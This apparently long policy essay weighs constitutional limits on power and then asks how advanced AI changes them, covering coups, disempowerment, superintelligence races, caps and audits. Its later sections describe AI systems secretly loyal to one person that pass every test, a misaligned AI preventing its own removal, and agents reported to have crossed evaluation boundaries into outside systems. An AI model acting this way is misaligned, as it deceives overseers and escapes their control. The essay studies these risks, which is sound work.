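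In the chapter *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule uses Hamilton's case against a ban on standing armies in peacetime. Hamilton thought such a ban would be futile, because Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had both needed troops to put down unrest at home. It would also leave people's property open to foreign invaders, and a conqueror might take away the liberty the ban was meant to protect. Hamilton added in *The Federalist 25* that rulers who break a fundamental law out of necessity set a precedent for breaking it without necessity.

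Vermeule concludes that the best amount of abuse of power is greater than zero, just as a city that wants any traffic must expect some accidents. He finds the same idea in *The Federalist 41*, where Madison writes that every power to do good involves discretion that somebody may misuse. Vermeule also considers whether a country can deal with abuses after they happen. That may be enough for a corrupt tax collector, but not for a general who has used the army to take over the courts.

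He presents the opposing case fairly in another chapter, *Precautionary Constitutionalism*. The pamphleteer Brutus, who opposed the constitution of 1787, held that a people should never authorise its rulers to do anything that would injure it. This rule ignores how likely the injury is. Hume's maxim that constitution makers should suppose every man a knave is easier to defend, because one can accept it without believing that most officials are knaves. The maxim may be justified if a bad official does much more harm than a good one does good, or if nobody knows how many officials will be bad.

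Vermeule answers that constitution makers should weigh all the risks, including those that come from a government with too little power. He says they shouldn't exaggerate the danger of abuse to make up for people's tendency to overlook it, because people misjudge the other dangers too. This is good advice, but it leaves open how much weight each risk deserves, and if Hamilton is right, nobody knows. Vermeule also suggests that limits on presidents might provoke them into abusing their power, though the review *A Fox in the Hedges* notes that he calls this possibility remote.

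### Two goods and two kinds of ruler

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan reached the opposite conclusion from Hamilton about narrow taxes. Most economists recommended taxing many things at low rates, because this raises a given sum with the least damage. Brennan and Buchanan objected that this advice assumes the government will stop once it has raised that sum. They asked which taxes people would allow if they were writing a constitution for a government that might take as much revenue as it could get. Such people would want to exempt some things from tax as insurance, even if they didn't think every government would take that much.

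A simple example shows what worries each side. Suppose a country's people buy only beer and cloth. If the state taxes each unit at t, they buy 100 − t units of each good, so the tax raises t(100 − t) from each good. The tax also does harm beyond the money it raises, because it puts some people off buying. At a tax of 10, people buy ten fewer units of each good. They would have gained between 0 and 10 from each of those units, or 5 on average, so they lose 50 per good. Economists call this lost surplus, and here it equals t²/2 for each good.

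The state needs 1,800 a year in revenue. A benign ruler who may tax both goods raises 900 from each with a tax of 10, and the lost surplus is 100 in total. If the constitution lets him tax only beer, he needs a tax t that satisfies t(100 − t) = 1,800, which is about 23.5. The lost surplus then rises to 277, much as Hamilton predicted.

A predatory ruler sets the tax that brings in the most money, which is 50 and raises 2,500 from each good he can reach. His interest in revenue keeps him from going above 50, but it gives him no reason to set a lower tax.

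| Ruler | Goods he may tax | Revenue | Revenue beyond the 1,800 needed | Lost surplus | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Beer and cloth | 1,800 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Benign | Beer only | 1,800 | 0 | 277 | 277 |
| Predatory | Beer and cloth | 5,000 | 3,200 | 2,500 | 5,700 |
| Predatory | Beer only | 2,500 | 700 | 1,250 | 1,950 |

The total cost counts all revenue beyond 1,800 as wasted. The restriction costs 177 a year under a benign ruler and saves 3,750 under a predatory one. If p is the chance that the ruler is predatory, the restriction pays when

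3,750p > 177(1 − p),

which means when p is greater than about 4.5 per cent. People who expect one ruler in twenty to be a predator should therefore accept the restriction, even though it makes the other nineteen govern a little worse. It makes no difference to this result if the predator also steals the 1,800, because he would steal it with or without the restriction.

Now suppose a war raises the state's need to 4,000. A benign ruler who can tax both goods meets it with a tax of about 27.6. If he can tax only beer, he can raise at most 2,500, and the country is 1,500 short.

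To include this danger, let w be the chance of such a war in any year and D the extra cost to the country if a benign ruler can't pay for it. Assume that a predatory ruler would keep the money and neglect the war anyway. The restriction then pays when

3,750p > (1 − p)[177(1 − w) + Dw].

Without taxes, buyers would value their beer and cloth at a total of 10,000 a year more than they paid for them. We can compare D with this figure to judge its size.

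| Extra cost of the war under the restriction (D) | Chance of a predator needed if w = 1% | Chance of a predator needed if w = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (one year's surplus) | 7% | 15% |
| 50,000 (five years') | 15% | 42% |
| 100,000 (ten years') | 24% | 58% |

Brennan and Buchanan's case for restricting government is clearly stronger if the worst that can happen is a bad tax. If the country may lose a war that costs it ten years' surplus, and such a war has a 5 per cent chance of breaking out each year, the restriction is worthwhile only if most rulers are predators. Whether to restrict the government therefore depends mainly on the size and likelihood of a disaster, which Hamilton said nobody could calculate.

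### Limits that cost less

In peacetime, allowing taxes on both goods but capping them at 10 would work better than a ban on taxing cloth. The cap wouldn't hinder a benign ruler, and a predator could raise only 1,800. But it would cripple the country in the war even more than the ban would. Raising the cap to 28 would solve that problem, but a predator could then collect 4,032 every year, about four-fifths of what he could take without a cap. A permanent limit loose enough for the worst year does little to restrain a predator in the others.

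Brennan and Buchanan also proposed choosing taxes that give even a selfish ruler a reason to do something useful. If he can tax only motoring, for example, he has to keep the roads in repair, because people drive less on bad ones. But it is hard to think of a tax that would give him a similar reason to pay for a navy.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes argues in *Passions and Constraint* (1995) that limits can make a government stronger, partly because people are more willing to cooperate with a ruler who can't cheat them. He draws on Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French defender of absolute monarchy who nevertheless advised kings to restrain themselves. A king who leaves his subjects' religion alone, for instance, avoids civil wars that would weaken him. The growth of England's public debt after 1688 may be another example, since a state that can't tax enough for a war may still be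 able to borrow.

In the tax example, a state that may tax only beer could borrow the missing 1,500 if the war lasted a year. In peacetime it can raise up to 700 a year more than it needs, so it could repay the loan within three years at 5 per cent interest. Lenders would agree only if they believed the ruler couldn't cancel the debt. A credible limit on his power to default would therefore let the state borrow what it couldn't raise in tax.

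Holmes's argument works for limits that win a government the trust of people whose help it needs. A ban on taxing cloth may encourage people to weave, but it doesn't make anyone more willing to lend to the government. Good credit is also dangerous, because it lets a predatory government borrow and spend money that people not yet born will have to repay through their taxes.

The most common solution is to lift the limits in an emergency. *Contracting for Catastrophe*, by the economist Stefan Voigt, reports that about 70 per cent of countries had a constitution with emergency provisions at the end of the Second World War, and about 90 per cent did by 2000. We should expect these provisions to save lives if Hamilton is right, and governments to misuse them if his critics are.

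### Emergency powers and natural disasters

In *Emergencies*, Voigt and his fellow economist Christian Bjørnskov examined whether constitutional emergency powers affect the number of deaths in natural disasters. They studied 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, using only years in which a natural disaster had affected at least one person in a thousand, which gave them 1,511 cases. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 according to whether it let the executive dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, and seize property or censor the media in an emergency. They compared the number of deaths, allowing for the number of people affected and each country's population, income and form of government, among other things.

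More people died where the executive had greater emergency powers. An increase of one standard deviation in the score for these powers, or about 0.18, was associated with roughly 16 per cent more deaths (95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 29 per cent). The power to suspend rights explained most of the pattern. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference. *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports the same association.

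They interpret the result as causal and suspect that governments use the extra powers for their own purposes. But the pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which is one reason for doubt. If the powers themselves caused deaths, one would expect them mainly where a government had activated the powers, though the estimates for declared emergencies are imprecise. Constitutions also seldom change, so the study mostly compares one country with another, and the countries may differ in ways the statistics don't account for.

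In another study, Bjørnskov and Voigt found some of those differences. Emergency powers tend to be stronger in countries with recent coups and weaker in countries prone to natural disasters. A country with recent coups may have poor rescue services regardless of its constitution, and a country used to earthquakes may handle them better. Either could produce the pattern even if the powers caused no deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that in their sample, emergency powers are almost uncorrelated with the share of people affected by disasters. That partly answers the point about earthquakes but not the one about coups.

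Even if the estimate is causal, it has little bearing on the powers Hamilton cared about most. He wanted a government to have plenty of money and troops, while the score measures power over parliament, property, the media and people's rights. Rescuers in a flood may need to take somebody's boat without asking, but it's hard to see why they would need to close a newspaper. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored seizing property together with censorship, and the combined estimate is too imprecise to show whether these powers help or harm.

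### Repression and unlawful emergencies

Bjørnskov and Voigt also say that serious disasters lead to more repression where the executive has greater emergency powers, but their figures don't support this. They measured repression with one index of physical safety, which covers abuses such as torture, and another of freedoms such as speech. None of the estimated effects of emergency powers on either index is statistically distinguishable from zero.

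There is stronger evidence of repression after terrorist attacks. In *This time is different* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt summarise their earlier finding that governments which declare an emergency after an attack repress people substantially more, and that their countries then suffer more attacks. But a government may declare an emergency because it already expects more attacks, so the declaration may not have caused them. *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, has the same problem. It followed sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency, but a democracy in crisis may be more likely to decline anyway.

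The Covid-19 pandemic made comparisons easier, because almost every country faced the same disease at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that many of them used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. In Serbia, the constitution required parliament to confirm the emergency. The government banned gatherings of more than a hundred people four days before declaring one, then argued that parliament could not meet. Other governments acted without declaring an emergency. India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament, and Argentina's president issued about fifty emergency decrees.

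These cases support Hamilton's suspicion that rulers will get around a limit. But Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg found in *The Bound Executive* (2021) that courts, legislatures and regional governments restrained the executive in many countries during the pandemic. A limit on emergency powers is therefore more useful where other institutions can still meet and act.

Studies of unlawful emergencies suggest that strict limits lead to less illegality, whereas Hamilton's warning about precedents implies that they lead to more, because rulers will have to break them. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, examined 853 declarations and classed 115, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and governments broke them more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among emergencies declared in response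 to domestic events, unlawful ones were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that democracies were substantially more likely than autocracies to have unlawful emergencies during the pandemic. More permissive emergency provisions again went with a higher risk. Surprisingly, so did a stronger rule of law, perhaps because courts and lawyers in such countries are better at noticing when a government breaks the rules. Permissive provisions may also be common in countries whose politicians already had little respect for limits. These studies can't show that tightening the rules would make a government obey them, but they don't support loosening the rules for that purpose either.

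## How advanced AI changes the argument

Writers on limiting power have assumed that a ruler needs other people to carry out his orders, because nobody had ever ruled without them. Even the governments that broke their own emergency rules in 2020 needed police to enforce their lockdowns. Advanced AI might remove that need. If one person or a small group controlled AI systems much more capable than anybody else's, those systems could do work that now takes thousands of willing subordinates. Nobody has governed a country this way, so the arguments about it are mostly forecasts, and the forecasters disagree.

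### From authority to capability

When Constant compared power to a weapon, he meant authority. An order from the Committee of Public Safety could put a man in prison only because a clerk copied it, a constable delivered it and a jailer locked the door. Constant could hope that public opinion would enforce a limit on authority, since these people might stop obeying.

An AI system is like the pistol of Rousseau's brigand in that it works whether or not anyone thinks its owner has a right to use it. A program can search a million private letters for him overnight. He still needs chips, electricity and some engineers, so he is not fully independent of other people. But a rule about what he is entitled to do protects people less than it would if he needed an office full of clerks, who could refuse to read the letters.

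Software is also easy to copy. A king could not duplicate a loyal guard, but the owner of an AI system can run as many copies as his computers allow. The ease of copying also threatens his monopoly, since spies may steal the system. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that secrets leaked to the Soviet Union even from the project that built the first atomic bomb.

Private companies build many of the most capable AI systems, and Constant's list of rights would protect those companies as owners of property. The political economist Andy Hall recounts in Reason (2026) that two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, warned Elon Musk as early as 2017 against a structure in which he could choose to "become a dictator".

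*AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns of two opposite dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. AGI could give a state enough surveillance and control to become despotic, or it could strengthen private actors so much that the state loses its legitimacy. Limiting the state's power helps prevent the first outcome but may make the second more likely.

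Much of Constant's case still applies. Nobody can know who will control a powerful system in ten years, and an error in a system that a whole government uses will spread further than one clerk's mistake. Companies and countries can also behave like Constant's parties out of office, calling AI dangerous in a rival's hands and necessary in their own. Hamilton's case also applies, because a country cannot predict how much capability it will need against an enemy that also has advanced AI.

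### The people a ruler needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if rulers no longer needed people's cooperation. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. This is the kind of coordination Weingast described, within an army. If machines that obeyed one person could replace the soldiers, he would not have to win anybody over. He might not even need to replace the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

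Many liberal safeguards depend on somebody's ability to refuse.

| Safeguard | Who may refuse | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant's duty not to help carry out unjust laws | Jailers, clerks and constables | Machines do their work |
| Hume's point that even a sultan must persuade his guards | The guards | Machines guard him |
| Court rulings against the government | Officials who receive illegal orders | The systems follow the ruler's orders and ignore the judge's |
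| Resistance by several groups at once, as in Weingast's model | Workers, taxpayers and soldiers | Strikes and unpaid taxes cost the ruler less |
| Myerson's court of supporters | The leader's own captains | He can keep power without captains |
| A parliament's control of the army's pay | Soldiers who want their wages | Machines draw no wages, though they need power and parts |

Elections also depend on people's ability to refuse orders, because a defeated president who tries to stay in office needs people to keep obeying him. *Liberty by Design* also points to whistleblowers, employees who tell the public what their organisation is doing. An organisation without employees has no potential whistleblowers.

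People have often carried out orders they should have refused. Soldiers guarded the camps that held Japanese Americans, and clerks and jailers served the Committee of Public Safety. Developers might build AI systems that respect the law more dependably than people do, but even a fairly dependable system could be a worse check on power than a group of undependable people.

Suppose an official wants to arrest his opponents just before an election. He needs ten constables, and any one of them can stop the plan by refusing. Each has only a 30% chance of refusing, and they decide independently.

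| Who makes the arrests | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| Ten constables | 3% |
| Three constables, and machines that obey any order | 34% |
| Only machines that obey any order | 100% |
| Ten machines running the same system, with a 90% chance that it refuses | 10% |

Each constable has a 70% chance of going along with the plan, but the chance that all ten do is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. The AI system in the last row is three times as likely as a constable to refuse. Yet the plan succeeds more than three times as often with ten copies of that system, because the copies tend to respond to the same order in the same way. The copies resemble the two keyholders from one family. The constables would also be a somewhat weaker safeguard if they all followed their sergeant's lead.

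### Loyalty and access

Forethought's researchers describe three risk factors, starting with a leader who openly obtains AI systems that put his instructions first. They imagine an army that buys robots during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. Putting the law first does not solve the problem, because people may disagree about what the law requires, as Englishmen did in 1642. The builders of a robot army would have to choose a side for every robot in advance, probably without knowing what the dispute would be about.

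An AI system's loyalty may also be hidden. Forethought's researchers think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. Once obedient AI systems had replaced most of his staff, he could tell those systems to build a new generation that secretly served him, and have that generation build the next. The resulting systems might pass every test, and ministries and armies might then adopt them. In demonstrations, researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought's report describes the deception possible in 2025 as basic and easy to discover, and says detection methods may improve. A hidden loyalty would be especially hard to guard against because citizens would see no breach to unite against until the system acted on it.

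The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Such access could help a small group seize power even in a country that had not automated its army. Rising costs may leave fewer companies able to compete, and governments may merge projects to keep them secure. Companies also have good reason to keep a system that can design weapons away from the public, but doing so limits access to fewer people. Inside a company, fewer people could end up using the strongest systems as AI takes over the research.

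All this assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. When Forethought published the report in April 2025, many researchers and industry leaders thought this was plausible within five or ten years, though the report acknowledges broad disagreement.

### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose control of their governments without anybody seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because states and markets cannot run without human work. This dependence on human work is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. A government funded by taxes on skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, just as Olson's autocrat had a reason to keep his country productive. If AI systems produced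 most of the wealth, a government could fund itself by taxing a few companies and would lose little by neglecting everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Norway, which found large oil fields in 1969, is an exception because it remained a democracy. But it already had a strong parliament and competing parties, so its example offers more hope for established democracies than for other countries.

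In this scenario elections would continue but matter less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws mean. An oversight board might need more AI systems to understand the first ones. A parliament that could not follow its advisers' reasoning would be much like Hayek's parliament with its economic planners. The result would resemble the elected guardian that Tocqueville feared, except that the state would no longer need its citizens.

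Competition could gradually reduce people's influence even if nobody wanted it to. Companies that kept people in charge of every decision might lose business to companies that did not, and states would fear falling behind other states. A list of forbidden acts gives little protection against this, because each step may be lawful and even popular. The loss would also be gradual, so citizens would have no clear breach to resist together.

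Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reply that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment. People who hand decisions to machines may keep the right to overrule them and the means to replace them, so anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why these safeguards would fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises gradual scenarios, arguing that they share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption.

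Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to recover it in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the profits persuading politicians and the public to let them continue. This is a good reason to expect people to struggle to reverse the process, but it does not show that they would fail.

### When the means is also the holder

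Constant compares power to a weapon and its holder to the arm that wields it. Both sides of the liberal debate rely on the two being separate when they ask whether to reduce a power or control who holds it. An AI system that pursued aims its owner had not set would be both the means of power and its holder. Hall makes a similar distinction in Reason between AI that enables a dictator and AI that becomes one.

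Katzke and Futerman explain how this could happen without anybody intending it. Developers may specify a goal badly, or specify it well but train a system that has a different one. Such a system might then acquire money, computers or influence, because these are useful for almost any goal. Experts disagree about how hard it would be to prevent this. Nguyen (2026) recounts in *Who May Command?* that public disclosures in July 2026 described AI agents that had crossed the boundaries of their evaluations and reached the systems of outside organisations, apparently because of configuration and containment failures. These incidents show that AI systems can act beyond the limits their operators meant to set, though this falls far short of seeking political power.

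The usual ways of controlling whoever holds power work badly when the holder is an AI system. Voters can judge a general by his battles, but a system that has behaved well in a minor task may behave differently when it controls more. The threat of dismissal can restrain a selfish ruler, but a system with some other aim might respond to that threat only while staying in power served its aim, and it would then have a reason to prevent its removal. Requiring two copies of a system to agree would add little protection if both had learned the same aim.

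Limits on an AI system's capability still work, because a system that cannot reach the army's computers cannot command the army, whatever its aims. Legal limits on the scope of its power do much less, because a law can punish the owner but does not by itself change what the system does. Advanced AI therefore partly supports Constant's argument for limiting the extent of power, as long as the limit applies to what the system can do.

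Pettit would still see a problem if an AI system had good aims, because people who could not stop it would depend on its goodwill, as Nora depended on Torvald's. Kramer would disagree if there were no chance that the system would interfere, but people would need very good evidence of that. A dictator who relied on such a system would need the same evidence. Forethought's researchers note that an AI with hidden aims could help someone stage a successful coup and later take power from him.

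### Whether winning a race would protect democracy

Some Americans argue that democracies must be the first to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) so that no dictatorship can use it against them. To test this argument, Katzke and Futerman accept two of its assumptions. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this.

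On those assumptions, a rival that expects to lose the race has a reason to attack before it ends. Losing control of the system would also be disastrous, since it could defeat any army. Even if the leading country avoided both dangers, the few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its enemies. A race makes this worse because the builders have to work quickly and in secret, which gives the public and the legislature little chance to influence them.

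Katzke and Futerman draw here on *Bounding Power*, a 2024 essay in *Isonomia Quarterly* by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh. They argue that liberal democracy grew out of a republican tradition of bounding despotic power, and that superintelligence may be too powerful to be bounded. In that case, the best outcome to hope for would be an enlightened despot.

One of their own examples helps show how much this danger matters. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about its survival will therefore build it.

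The example leaves out the chance that the Americans who control the system use it to end self-government. Call this chance c, and assume that this outcome is at least as bad as the others and that building the system first removes the danger from China. The risk of building it is then 0.1 + 0.9c, which is greater than 0.2 when c is above about 11%.

| Chance that China builds it if the United States does not | Danger at home (c) above which building is the greater risk |
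|---|---|
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 44% |

Whether the race makes sense therefore depends on how far Americans can trust the people who would win it for them, and on how likely China is to build the system. If both countries held back, neither would need to take the risk, so Katzke and Futerman believe that each would prefer restraint if it were confident that the other was also holding back.

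A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay, *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation. An authoritarian state loses nothing at home by concentrating power, whereas a democracy that does so loses its advantage, which is variety.

A president who controlled a superintelligence might not need millions of people to govern the country. The Manhattan Project may therefore be a poor guide to the risks of developing AI centrally and in secret, even though the American government ran the project that way and the country remained a democracy. Atomic bombs cannot collect taxes, watch dissidents or replace a police force, so a president who controlled every bomb in the country would still need millions of people to govern it.

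### Doubts about speed and monopoly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and predict that it will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing new methods, turning them into products, and getting people to adopt them. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity had done little for productivity, because factory owners still had to rebuild their factories around it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

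Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. They think people and organisations will mostly remain in control, and that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They consider this the most typical outcome but don't claim to be certain.

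If they are right, countries will have time to adapt their institutions. This is a good reply to predictions that AI will soon replace most workers, but a weaker one to the fear of a coup. An economy changes slowly because millions of people have to change how they work, but an army can adopt a system on the orders of a few people, and a group with exclusive access to the technology can use it without it spreading at all. Safety rules often slow the adoption of dangerous products, but a ruler who wants obedient machines may be in charge of those rules. The sepsis tool suggests a different source of delay, which is that a plotter has to rely on systems nobody has tested in a real coup and may go to prison if they fail.

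Others doubt that anyone could keep a lead for long. Katzke and Futerman themselves consider lasting military dominance unlikely if AI improves gradually, because rivals would see it coming and interfere, and the advances would spread across borders. Forethought's researchers answer that a leading company could extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotaging them. They also think that having several leading companies would still carry some danger, though much less than having a single project.

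In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk (an unlikely but very damaging outcome) and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Even an unlikely disaster can justify substantial precautions, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

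## Proposals to cap, control or spread AI capability

Proposals for dealing with concentrated AI capability divide along the same lines as the liberal debate over power. Some people want to stop anyone from building the most capable systems, much as Constant wanted to deny certain powers to every ruler. Others would let companies or governments build them and try to control the builders. Still others want so many people to have capable AI that nobody can use it to rule the rest. A country can't fully adopt all three at once. For example, if a company publishes its best model for anyone to copy, no auditor can control who uses it afterwards.

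### Capping what anyone may build

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* cites threats to national security and possible human extinction among the reasons, and criticizes companies for pursuing the technology without broad public consent. The institute's early count was almost 65,000 signatories, including eight Nobel laureates, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon.

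The signatories share Constant's premise that some powers are too dangerous for anyone to hold, and they don't exempt their own country or a company they admire. But they would let a consenting public lift the ban, whereas Constant thought even a unanimous people could not grant certain powers.

The statement does not explain how to enforce a ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that tries to explain how. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Members would also monitor every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost roughly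 half a million dollars in 2025. Sixteen H100s perform perhaps 6 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would need about five years to reach the limit.

A fixed limit would weaken with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in under seven years. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. This ban conflicts with the liberty to publish, which is one of the rights Constant lists. He made an exception for writing that provokes a wrongful act, and MIRI could argue that the exception covers instructions for building superintelligence. But an official would have to decide which papers on mathematics or chip design count as such instructions.

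Leaders of AI companies have proposed milder measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI paused training of its latest models that month after its agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported, but a company can end a pause it imposed on itself.

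Governments had not agreed to any cap by early October 2026. Axios reported in September that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on superintelligence. A few days later, according to CBS News, President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

One objection is that a cap would deprive people of the benefits of better AI, such as new medicines. Suppose that more capable AI would save a million lives a year and that a treaty delays it by ten years. Ten million people would then die whom the AI would have saved. Since about eight billion people are alive, the treaty would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Supporters of a cap think it would lower that chance by much more. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can estimate such chances well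 enough to base policy on them. The calculation also leaves out the danger that enforcing the treaty would produce a tyranny.

That danger is the enforcement regress on a world scale, since anyone strong enough to decide who may train AI is well placed to train it themselves. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, openly accepts much of this. It proposes giving one international body the exclusive right to build advanced AI while everyone else observes a moratorium.

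MIRI would rely on the members to monitor one another. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under a 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Each side could inspect the other's bases but not give orders there, and by 1991 the two had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. By contrast, the 1972 convention against biological weapons provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. The missile treaty needed no stronger power to enforce it, because either side could respond to a breach by building missiles again. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

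Mutual inspection works best between rivals of similar strength and offers less to a small country. MIRI's draft would let the coalition act against countries that try to build superintelligence. Nobody could restrain Washington and Beijing if they agreed to misuse that power.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has described a monitor with less power. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggests, as an emergency measure, that large AI chips should stop working unless three international bodies all sign a permission each week. The same signatures would serve every chip in the world, so the bodies could stop all the chips but could not single out their enemies'. They would have what Montesquieu called a power of rejecting. Even this power could do harm. If each body had an independent 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least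 one stoppage in a year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or 79%. A body could also demand concessions by threatening to withhold its signature and shut down computers that hospitals depend on.

### Controlling the builders

Hamilton argued that a country cannot know how much power it will need. Anyone who agrees has reason to accept capable AI and focus on who builds it. Many companies and legislators take this view, and their proposals differ mainly in how easily the builder can escape the controls placed on it.

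A company's own safety policy is the easiest limit to escape. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor and Transformer reported that in February 2026 the company dropped this commitment for periods when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The change was not unreasonable, since a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the company could rewrite the rule that was supposed to bind it, as Parliament did with the Septennial Act.

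Evaluators who work inside a company can at least tell outsiders when it breaks its commitments. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. They will be useful if they can publish their findings without the company's permission and the company cannot dismiss them for it, but under a voluntary commitment the company decides whether to meet these conditions.

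On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The accord gives the public a standard for criticising the companies, much as Madison hoped a bill of rights would for criticising the government, but each company remains free to withdraw.

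A statute can remove that freedom. In 2024 California's legislature voted to require yearly outside audits of the developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 he signed a weaker bill that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026, Reuters reported.

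Auditors may depend financially on the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000 it earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing. A law can reduce this problem by letting a public body choose the auditor and by forbidding the auditor to sell the company anything else. But the public body then needs to hire experts who could earn far more at the companies they oversee.

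Others want the government to run the most advanced projects. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Its defenders can argue that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But the president would then control the most capable AI as well as the army, and Congress and the courts could restrain the president only through officials whose work the AI might take over.

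### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, fought over which of them should control a capable AI model, Claude. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military customers use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can choose and attack targets by itself.

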